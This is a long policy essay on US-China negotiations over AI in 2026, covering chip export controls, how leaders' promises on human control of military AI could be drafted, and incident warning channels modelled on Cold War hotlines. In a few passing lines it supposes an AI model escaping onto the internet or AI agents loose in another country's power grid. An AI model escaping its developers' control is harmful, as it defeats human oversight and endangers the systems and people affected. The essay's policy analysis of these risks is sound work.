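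On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Under its new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training a leading model takes at least 10,000 chips, so the rule also affects much smaller projects. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes. Most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, because Washington thinks chips are especially likely to leak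 from there.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. Bessent, the chief American negotiator on AI safety, was also tightening the restrictions China most resents, because his Treasury had helped to write the rule.

Even so, the leaders reached their understanding on human involvement in major military decisions. The Straits Times reports that Bessent told CNBC the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

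Shenzhen and the September summit are the best evidence for negotiating the issues separately. In the invented example, China would refuse a notification rule unless it got something on chips. In September it accepted a channel for AI incidents anyway. China may have thought the channel was worth having, or that joining would commit it to little. Either way, a concession on chips would have been wasted.

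The AI talks may still have been linked to trade, though not to chips. The same summit extended the tariff truce by two months and advanced a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Even if Greer kept chips out of the AI meeting, Beijing could still judge the visit as a whole.

Timing is another reason to separate safety talks from the chip dispute. That dispute can last for years, and an AI accident might happen before it ends. If China will share warnings only after it gets chip relief, both countries go without warnings until Congress and the Pentagon agree to that relief. China would also have a reason to demand concessions for measures it would take anyway in its own interest. And Washington can't easily recover the chips once Chinese companies have them, but China could stop honouring a safety promise the next day.

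Supporters of linkage can reply that cooperation without it will remain vague and require little. A channel for incidents does not require China to slow down or show foreigners how its models work. A testing rule with access for foreign experts would require much more, and the country that is behind has little reason to accept one without getting something in return. American chips are one of the few things Washington can offer that might persuade China to agree. Linkage could also help with enforcement, since the United States could release chips in stages and stop if China broke its promise.

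Some subjects cannot be separated from the dispute over chip exports. A cap on AI training would work by counting and monitoring chips, so a Chinese negotiator would ask how many China could buy. If it could buy none of the best ones, the cap would look like another export control, but one that Beijing had agreed to.

Broad relief from chip export controls has almost no chance in Washington, so any bargain would have to be narrower. Trump has suggested that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If he means to allow the sales anyway, committing to a date would be a small concession. But China has ordered few of the H200 chips it can already buy under licence, so it might not offer much in return for a promise of older technology later.

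Beijing might be more interested in protection from new restrictions. Triolo said Chinese officials regard any new control as a breach of the truce that Trump and Xi reached in October 2025. He said they would respond by limiting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. They are particularly worried about the MATCH Act, a bill to make American allies such as Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of chip-making equipment as tightly as Washington does. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit called such measures "a pretty big red line for China".

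Trump could promise not to issue new rules himself, but he would have trouble promising that Congress would not legislate. Senators have put the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill, which makes it harder to stop. The House has passed a bill on remote access to chips, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Guo Shan, a partner at Hutong Research, told CNA that this left Trump less room to deliver what he had promised. A freeze on new restrictions would therefore risk the involuntary defection that Putnam described.

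Putnam's idea that a divided government can be easier to deal with has not helped much here either. Treasury and Commerce have quarrelled openly over chips, which in theory gives Beijing allies in Washington. Guo thought the split made Washington harder to deal with. The Chinese can see the fight, she said, but "they don't really know who they can talk to".

For now, Washington should negotiate incident warnings and human control of nuclear weapons separately from chips, because Washington and Beijing each have their own reasons to want them. If Washington wants China to accept inspections or limits on training, it will have to discuss chips, and its negotiators will need to involve Congress before they make an offer.

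## Turning leaders' promises into written terms

Once two governments want the same restraint, drafters have to put it in writing. Leaders can leave a meeting with different ideas of what they promised, and may not find out until one of them acts. Drafters expose such disagreements earlier because they have to word the rule clearly enough for an officer or an engineer to know what it forbids.

A drafter decides what each word means and which cases it covers, then has to express the same meaning in the other language. Reports of Xi's remarks on AI in Shenzhen show how easily translation can change a meaning. In the English version of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI, but Rediff quotes the state news agency as writing "security risks". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*,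 for both ideas. An American official would call a model's malfunction a safety problem and its theft by a foreign hacker a security problem. If the two governments promised to tell each other about *anquan* incidents, the Americans could not tell from the word alone whether China expected to hear about thefts as well as accidents.

Drafters sometimes deliberately choose wording that each government can read in its own way, so that both can sign while they still disagree. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. It works better when the disputed point can wait, and goes wrong when someone soon has to act on it, as happened with submarine missiles in SALT I.

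### The Shanghai Communiqué

When President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, the two countries had no diplomatic relations, and the main obstacle was Taiwan. The United States still recognised the Nationalist government there as the government of China and had a treaty to defend the island, which Beijing regarded as its own territory.

Henry Kissinger had brought Beijing a conventional draft the previous October that emphasized what the two governments had in common. Premier Zhou Enlai rejected it and proposed that each government state its own views separately, including where they clashed. Much of the final communiqué follows that plan, with separate passages for "the U.S. side" and "the Chinese side", so neither government had to endorse the other's passage.

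In its passage on Taiwan, the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and says it "does not challenge that position". In 1972 the governments in Beijing and Taipei both held that view, because each claimed to be the rightful government of all China. The Americans could therefore report the view without saying whether it was correct.

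Nixon had kept the State Department out of most of the drafting, and its officials saw the text only near the end of the trip. Marshall Green, the assistant secretary for East Asia, had taken no part in the negotiation, but he noticed an omission that the negotiators had missed. The text reaffirmed American commitments to other Asian allies but left out the defence treaty with Taiwan, so readers might have concluded that Nixon was abandoning the island. Kissinger reopened the talks that night and got the passage changed so that it no longer singled out the other treaties. He also reaffirmed the commitment to Taiwan at a press conference.

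The translation caused trouble in 1979, when the two governments established diplomatic relations. The English text again said that Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position, but the Chinese text replaced the weaker verb of 1972 with *chengren*, which usually means "recognise". Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told senators that the United States treated the English word as decisive, and each government has kept its own reading since.

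The ambiguity has lasted for more than half a century because nobody had to decide Taiwan's status to trade, exchange ambassadors or cooperate against the Soviet Union. But the argument never stopped, and it still depends on small differences between verbs. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that Xi, at the White House in September 2026, urged the United States to "oppose" Taiwanese independence. Xinhua reported that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" it. If the United States adopted Xi's wording, it might have to act against independence instead of staying out of the matter.

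### Vladivostok and the five-year treaty

President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev left a different kind of gap when they met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974. They agreed on two ceilings, the same for both countries, which met the demand for equality that Congress had made after SALT I:

- 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers in total.
- 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads that could each hit a separate target.

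The leaders hoped to sign a treaty in 1975, but their negotiators then found they disagreed about what counted towards the limit of 2,400. One dispute was over a new Soviet bomber, which NATO called the Backfire. The Americans thought it could reach the United States, at least if it refuelled in the air or did not have to return. The Soviet Union said it was a medium-range aircraft and therefore outside the limit.

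The other dispute concerned American cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that a bomber could release far from its target. The Soviet Union said the leaders had agreed to count every missile with a range of more than 600 kilometres that a bomber carried. The Americans replied that they had meant only ballistic missiles, though the word "ballistic" had been left out. A hundred bombers with 20 cruise missiles each would use up 100 places under the American reading and at least 2,000 under the Soviet one.

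Kissinger explored a compromise in Moscow in January 1976, but the Pentagon opposed it and Ford was facing an election. President Jimmy Carter proposed much lower ceilings in March 1977, but Brezhnev refused to abandon the Vladivostok numbers.

Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It kept the total of 2,400 but required both countries to come down to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Each bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted toward both the total and the limit of 1,320, which now covered such bombers as well as missiles with multiple warheads. In return, the treaty limited the average number of cruise missiles per bomber to 28. Its limits did not cover the Backfire bomber, but Brezhnev gave Carter a separate written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give it the range to reach the United States or build it any faster. The drafters also wrote counting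 rules, such as one that counted every missile of a type as having multiple warheads if the country had ever tested that type with them, so neither side needed to look inside the other's missiles.

The leaders agreed on the ceilings in two days of talks, but negotiating the definitions took more than four and a half years. By then détente was failing. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. It never took effect, although both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

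Ford and Brezhnev might have reached no agreement if they had insisted on settling cruise missiles first, and the numerical limits they agreed on survived a change of president. But leaving cruise missiles unsettled led to a delay, during which the disputed weapons moved much closer to service. If negotiators took as long to define an AI system, their definition would describe technology several generations old by the time anyone signed it.

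### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The understanding between Biden and Xi was far shorter than either precedent. After they met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary included the same point. The two governments published these accounts but did not sign a document.

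Jake Sullivan (2026), Biden's national security adviser, says in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He admits that it may look like an easy agreement, because hardly anyone wants to hand nuclear weapons to a machine. But Beijing was inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and had long resisted talks on nuclear arms. Those talks resumed in November 2023 but soon stalled.

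Russia made the decision harder for China because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Sullivan writes that a bilateral agreement would "open daylight" between Moscow and Beijing. If China accepted the principle, Russia would be the only one of the three countries that had not, and China would have sided with the United States against its closest major partner on a nuclear question.

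Shortly before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge limits on the use of AI in controlling nuclear warheads. The meeting produced only a plan for talks on AI, and the sentence on nuclear control appeared a year later.

Sullivan helped to direct the negotiation, so he has a reason to stress how hard it was, and he does not say which words took the time. The sentence agreed in Lima is narrower than Washington's 2022 policy, though, which also required a human in the steps that *inform* a president's decision. It covers only the decision, so it leaves out software that sorts warnings or ranks options. The word "maintain" also implies that humans are already in control in both countries, so neither had to admit to a problem or promise a change. These choices probably made the text easier to accept, but they also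 allow a government to put much more AI into its command system without contradicting the sentence.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November 2026. Asked about AI, Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The same day, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He described the guardrails as a future step and gave no details. The US-funded broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

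The third account, Xinhua's report, says that the two sides "agreed" to map out an action plan for their relationship, but it attributes the sentence about keeping AI under human control to Xi. He had already told Trump at the White House in September that AI's development should always be under human control, so the phrase was not a concession he made in Shenzhen. This does not show that Bessent was wrong, since official reports leave things out and Beijing may not have wanted to advertise a promise that restricts its own armed forces. But an American negotiator who wanted to hold China to the understanding could not point to any Chinese text.

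The table sets Bessent's version and Xinhua's beside the 2024 sentence.

| | White House, 2024 | Bessent, 2026 | Xinhua, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Using nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" in one phrase, "major military actions" in the next | None named |
| Human role | "Control" over the decision | "Involved"; SI not "autonomous" | "Control" over AI |
| Who is committed | Both leaders "affirmed" the need | Both leaders agreed, according to Bessent | Xi calls on both countries to act |

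"Involved" is the weakest description of the human role. An analyst who checks the data before a computer picks a target is involved, and so is an officer who presses a button because of an instruction on a screen. Taken literally, Bessent's phrase means that the AI makes the decision and a human takes part somewhere in the process. "Control" is a stronger term because a person who controls a decision must at least be able to refuse.

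But the word "control" applies to different things in the two texts. In the 2024 text, humans were to control a particular decision, while in Xi's sentence they are to control AI in general. That could mean that a government must be able to switch off a model, or that a company must stop it from escaping onto the internet. A country could satisfy Xi's sentence with good computer security and still let software choose targets, as long as someone could shut it down.

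Bessent used "major" in only some of his phrases, and the rule's scope depends on it. If humans must be involved in *any* military decision an AI makes, navies could not let a ship's guns fire automatically at an incoming missile, as several already do. If the rule covers only major actions, they could, and a drone could also attack a single truck without human involvement. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes a third version from the same interview, which applies only to the start of an operation: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

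### What a draft article would have to settle

A drafter might begin with something like this invented text:

*Neither Party shall begin a major military action on the basis of a decision by an AI system unless a responsible human official has authorised that action.*

The sentence is already stricter than Bessent's, because it requires someone to authorise the action. It still leaves most of the work undone.

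Negotiators first have to agree on what to call the technology. According to CBS News, the White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua, reporting from Shenzhen, used "artificial intelligence". Trump treats the two as synonyms, but a lawyer could argue that a rule about super intelligence covers only the most advanced models, and not an ordinary program that controls a missile battery.

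The drafters would next have to define a major action, which they could do by the number of people it is likely to kill, the kind of weapon or the target. A threshold based on deaths would be hard to apply before an attack, and it would miss a strike on an early-warning satellite, which might kill nobody and still bring two countries close to nuclear war. A list of targets would be easier for officers to follow. It might include the other party's nuclear forces, its early-warning satellites and radars, and its national leadership. Anything the drafters left off the list would become more attractive to planners, as cruisers did after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships.

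The timing of approval also matters. Suppose a general authorises the launch of 500 drones at dawn, and the drones spend the day finding and attacking targets he has never seen. His approval of the launch is enough to satisfy the invented article. To prevent this, the parties would have to require new approval after a set time or whenever the drones left an agreed area.

The approving official also needs enough time and independent evidence to refuse, as with a nuclear launch. The drafters could set a minimum rank for that official. Soldiers would object that a missile defence crew has only seconds to decide. An exemption for defence would answer that objection, but the drafters would then have to say whether destroying the launcher that fired the missile counts as defence.

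Finally, the invented article says "shall", whereas in 2024 the leaders only affirmed a need. Governments that could accept "should" might refuse "shall", particularly when nobody has proposed a way to check compliance. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. China's armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than their enemies, which would add to that pressure. Liao also said there was still a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or prolong a war. The drafters could start by having officers from both countries go through such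 scenarios and mark the ones in which they would insist on a human decision. Lawyers could then write terms for the scenarios that both sides marked.

### New START and the first three-way summit

Trump and Xi also met Putin in Shenzhen that day, in the first meeting of the three presidents. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired on 5 February. It had capped warheads, limited each country to 700 deployed launchers and 800 in total, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) reports that Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The Trump administration defended letting the treaty lapse, arguing that it was obsolete without China.

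China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia and does not want limits on them. RTVE cites estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that China's arsenal grew from 100–200 warheads in 2006 to more than 600 in 2026, while the United States and Russia hold about 90 per cent of the world's total. According to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said before the summit that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda.

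AI seemed to offer a way round this. On 11 November the South China Morning Post reported that officials from the three countries had spent weeks looking for subjects on which their leaders could agree. According to The Moscow Times' summary of the report, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons had largely dropped off the list, and the officials were concentrating on guardrails for AI in nuclear command. RBC-Ukraine's *Україну відсунуть на другий план?* adds that one of the report's sources considered this fairly simple because nobody would have to change policy drastically. Beijing had also offered to discuss nuclear transparency instead of holding full arms-control talks.

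The governments were still arguing about the format. Vedomosti's *Россия, США и Китай ведут переговоры по повестке насчет ИИ* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 10 November that Beijing wanted each leader to read out a prepared statement, while Washington wanted a freer conversation. Both formats have drawbacks for drafters, because a scripted meeting can approve only what officials have already agreed, while a free conversation may produce a promise that nobody has written down.

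Russia was the most cautious of the three about AI. It took part in the exchange of proposals, but Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* says it was wary of formal restrictions on nuclear command systems because they could limit its freedom of action. Its automatic systems give it a reason for caution. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter, one of these systems, was still in service, and a rule on automation in nuclear command would raise questions about how it works.

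Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a state institute for international relations in Moscow, argued that the presidents should not discuss the subject. He told Lenta.ru in *Целесообразность темы ИИ для встречи Трампа, Путина и Си Цзиньпина оценили* (2026) that nobody was ready for serious transparency in this area, and that well-meaning slogans raised more questions than they settled when the technology was changing so quickly. He thought working discussions at the United Nations were enough for now. The UN General Assembly had passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command in late 2025. He also doubted the newspaper's report, because China had shown no earlier interest in nuclear transparency.

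The three presidents talked for about an hour and a half. Chinese state media had listed AI among the expected topics, according to LB.ua's *Путін Сі та Трамп ухвалили спільну декларацію за підсумками зустрічі* (2026). Their joint declaration, which Global Times' *Full text* (2026) prints in English, is about 220 words long and has four points:

1. The three countries committed themselves to reforming the United Nations.
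2. They plan to increase supplies of refined petroleum products.
3. They agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration does not mention AI, and neither does the Russian version in Interfax's *Текст* (2026). If the officials had drafted a pledge on AI in nuclear command, it was not in the published text. Russian caution is a plausible explanation, but the newspaper's sources may have been too optimistic, or the officials may have run out of time, since they were still arguing about the format nine days before the meeting.

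The English and Russian versions differ slightly. In the English version, the leaders "recognized" the principle of state consent, while in the Russian they "note" it, which is weaker. The English version also holds that a nuclear war must never be "fought", and the Russian that nobody must ever "unleash" one. A Russian official could argue that the Russian wording forbids starting a nuclear war but not fighting one that somebody else has started. That difference dates from 1985, when Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used the formula, and it has done no visible harm because no government has had to apply the sentence to a particular act. The versions of a rule on AI in nuclear command would have to match much more closely, because engineers would need to build systems that complied with it.

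The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said it could start a dialogue on nuclear risks. But he saw no reason to expect negotiations soon, let alone discuss their format. RTVE reports that he also wanted any agreement to cover "all the factors" that affect strategic stability, including new technologies for military use. That would let diplomats bring AI back into the talks, but it would also tie AI to every other dispute about strategic weapons. Diplomats might then have to settle all of those disputes before they could agree on a sentence about human control.

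### Do such statements lead to treaties?

A short statement can prepare for a treaty by settling a principle and showing ministries that their leaders want a result. It can also take a treaty's place, because leaders get credit as soon as they announce a safeguard, while a binding text would require them to argue with generals and legislators over every definition. Once the public believes the problem is being handled, leaders are under less pressure to have those arguments.

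The history of the sentence about nuclear war supports both views. Chernenko, in *Формула успеха*, describes how hard Russia worked to get American presidents to repeat it. In October 2018 Moscow gave the first Trump administration a draft statement and received no answer. State Department sources later told her newspaper, Kommersant, that officials feared North Korea and Iran would conclude that the United States was not prepared to use nuclear weapons against them. A 2020 proposal that all five permanent members of the Security Council adopt the sentence also failed because Washington resisted. Biden joined Putin in adopting it in June 2021, and the five powers did so together in January 2022. Chernenko counts Trump's acceptance in Shenzhen as a victory for Russian diplomacy.

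A government that refuses a sentence for years evidently thinks the words matter, but the words have not reliably led to further agreement. After Reagan and Gorbachev issued the formula in November 1985, their governments agreed to ban medium-range missiles in 1987 and to cut long-range weapons in 1991. After the five powers repeated it in January 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine within eight weeks, and Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert a few days later. The sentence was the same both times, but in 1985 American and Soviet delegations were already meeting in Geneva with draft limits to discuss, and Gorbachev wanted to reduce the arms race. In 2022 the officials had only a new round of exploratory talks, and Putin was preparing a war.

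The follow-up to a summit is therefore a better guide to its value than the wording of its declaration. The leaders at Vladivostok sent their numbers straight to a delegation that was already at work. The three presidents in Shenzhen named no negotiators and set no date for their nuclear dialogue. Peskov had said in September that arms control was complex and would need long negotiations between experts, according to RIA Novosti's *В Кремле назвали диалог по контролю над вооружениями сложной темой* (2026).

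The American and Chinese governments are somewhat better placed because they have already arranged an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. Sullivan wants sustained talks between senior officials and regards even modest steps as a foundation for later ones. He points out that the nuclear arms-control system took years to devise and decades of work to maintain. But Trump's promise of joint guardrails fits poorly with his opposition to what he calls "globalist regulation". So far, only Bessent has described what the leaders agreed about military AI.

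American and Chinese officials could test the understanding fairly soon. Xinhua says they are to write an action plan for the whole relationship, and The Straits Times expects Trump and Xi to meet again in Miami in December. American officials could propose Bessent's sentence, in both languages, for the plan or for a text from the meeting. If China accepts it, drafters will have a starting point. A refusal would at least show that the two leaders understood their agreement differently. Washington could also ask China to repeat the 2024 sentence first. Diplomats often begin with words the other government has already accepted, because that government then has to explain any refusal to repeat them.

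### Three powers writing rules for everyone

A text that the United States, China and Russia write alone may suit them better than it suits other countries. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026), Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London called the declaration's criticism of international courts its most interesting part. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he said. The International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, and none of the three countries is a member. The declaration doesn't mention Ukraine, whose territory Russia occupies. Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) notes that it also omits the inviolability of borders.

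The objection is weaker for a promise by the three countries to keep humans in charge of their own nuclear weapons. Other countries would also be safer, without having to give anything up. The three can also probably agree on such a promise faster than a conference of all the world's governments could.

It is much stronger for definitions. If the three countries decided that only attacks on nuclear forces, satellites and national leaders were "major", each would protect what it most fears losing. The rule would not cover an autonomous attack on a town in a smaller country, and the three could later present their definition as the accepted standard to governments that had been excluded from the talks and had no chance to object.

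Three governments also negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 without consulting most of the world. But the treaty restricted their own testing and reduced fallout everywhere, and they then opened it to all other states. More than a hundred had signed by the end of the year. France and China refused, and both later tested bombs in the atmosphere.

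## Warning channels for serious AI incidents

On the morning of 28 April 1986, instruments at a Swedish nuclear power station picked up radioactive dust from outside the plant, and the wind direction suggested it had come from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked several government agencies whether there had been an accident, and the agencies said they knew of none. That evening, two days after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, Soviet television admitted that the reactor was damaged.

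At the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Sweden had a working communication line to Moscow, but the Soviet government had no duty to report such events promptly. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that created this duty for nuclear accidents. Sweden and the Soviet Union also lacked an agreed procedure for what happens after a warning, such as who confirms it, what evidence follows and what both governments refrain from doing while they check.

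In September 2026, the United States and China announced a communication line for AI incidents. They have not published a requirement to use it or a procedure to follow afterwards.

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded and translated. To send coded telegrams home, the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, handed them to a bicycle messenger. By the end of the crisis Khrushchev was announcing his decisions on Radio Moscow because it was faster.

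The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each leader wrote in his own language and translators at the other end worked from the text, which gave both sides a written record and a little time to think. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

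The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled that a duty officer rang to tell him Premier Kosygin was on the hotline. McNamara asked why the officer was calling him, and learned that the American end was in the Pentagon. Technicians then had to connect it to the White House. By this account, nearly four years of hourly tests had confirmed that the machines worked, but not that a message would reach the president.

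The most useful message of that war came three days later, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have taken warplanes heading for the war zone as the start of an American intervention. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt.

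In September 1971, the two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The 1963 memorandum had not obliged either leader to send anything. Under the 1971 agreement, the country responsible for such an incident also had to try to make the weapon harmless, and either government could ask the other for information about other unexplained nuclear incidents.

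In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed that each could also ask the other about serious cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had exchanged arms-control notices since 1988. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow's reply was noncommittal, and the agreement provided no further step for Washington to take.

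### Incidents at Sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other constantly, and their captains sometimes tried to force each other off course. On two consecutive days in May 1967, Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

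A hotline between leaders could not help two captains who were a minute from collision. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two navies' chiefs signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, gave the captains rules to follow on the spot:

- A ship shadowing another had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision and could not manoeuvre in ways that endangered or embarrassed it.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
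- Pilots could not stage mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Ships had to signal their intentions with flags, lights or radio, and warn others when submarines were exercising underwater.
- Each country had to broadcast a warning, usually three to five days ahead, before doing anything that endangered ships or aircraft.

The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances. The Americans refused, and the agreement left the safe distance to the captains' judgement.

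It also covered what happened after an incident. The navies exchanged information on collisions and other incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Once a year, delegations met in private to review the past year's cases, often with photographs and charts. The delegates were mostly naval officers who knew what a ship could and could not do. An American admiral could complain about a particular captain without making a diplomatic protest.

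The agreement had an early test in October 1973, when another Arab–Israeli war drew some 150 American and Soviet ships into the Mediterranean. There was no serious collision. That is only one case, and both governments had other reasons for caution. But the yearly meetings under the agreement also continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts between the two governments suffered.

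Clear communication between ships could not prevent a collision that a government wanted. In February 1988, two American warships asserted a right of passage by entering Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. Soviet ships warned them by radio and then deliberately bumped them.

### Unanswered calls in 2001 and 2023

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities detained them.

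The two countries had set up a line between their presidents in 1998 and signed an agreement that year under which their armed forces met to discuss safety at sea. The agreement had no signals or rules of conduct like those of 1972. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but no one returned his calls for about 12 hours. The presidents did not use their line, and diplomats spent 11 days negotiating a letter of regret before China released the crew.

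On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

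The two silences probably had different causes. In 2001 officials may have been waiting for instructions, because few Chinese officers can speak to a foreign government in a crisis before the leadership has decided on a position. A better phone line would not have solved that problem. In 2023 China gave a reason for declining the call, so its silence was deliberate and served as a protest.

Refusing to talk works as a protest when the other side wants the conversation more. American ships and planes patrol near China, while Chinese forces seldom patrol near the United States, so Beijing has reason to fear that a reliable crisis line would make the patrols safer and therefore more frequent. Li Shangfu, Wei's successor, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for other countries' ships and aircraft to stay away. The Soviet and American navies, by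 contrast, shadowed each other's ships equally often, and both could lose sailors.

Warning channels also benefit from routine use. Under New START, the American and Russian centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices in about 12 years, or nearly six a day. The staff knew the forms, and answering a notice was not a concession. When governments save a line for emergencies, using it becomes a political act, and its operators get little practice.

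A government is likely to be less tempted to leave a warning about an AI incident unanswered, since refusing to hear about AI agents loose in its own power grid would mainly hurt its own country. The government whose model has escaped is more tempted to stay quiet, because it may hope that nobody will notice the intrusion, or at least that nobody will trace it back.

### The AI alert channel in 2026

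China and the United States promised to hold talks on AI after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The promise did not mention incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Shortly before the September summit, two unofficial experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on military AI published more specific proposals, which The Straits Times summarised in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyberattacks and defences might escalate before people could intervene. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure, partly because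 the victim might not know whether the attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction.

Officials worked on the channel as part of the trade talks that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng opened on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the two teams held a first session on AI during the four days of talks, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to meet again by the end of November. The two governments announced the result at the end of Xi's visit that week. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

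The two announcements were nearly identical except for the name of the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House text established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text used "AI" for both. The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the American term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using its own.

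That reply was good diplomacy, because Trump could keep his claim and China did not have to change its policy. The two sides have continued to use their own wording. On 10 November Bessent spoke at a dinner in New York about the new dialogue on superintelligence, but Xinhua's report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), said he had spoken about artificial intelligence.

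The two names could lead to missed alerts if Washington reserved "super intelligence" for the most advanced models. Drafters can avoid this by defining a reportable incident by what happened, such as unauthorised entry into a hospital's network, and letting each government use its own name for the software.

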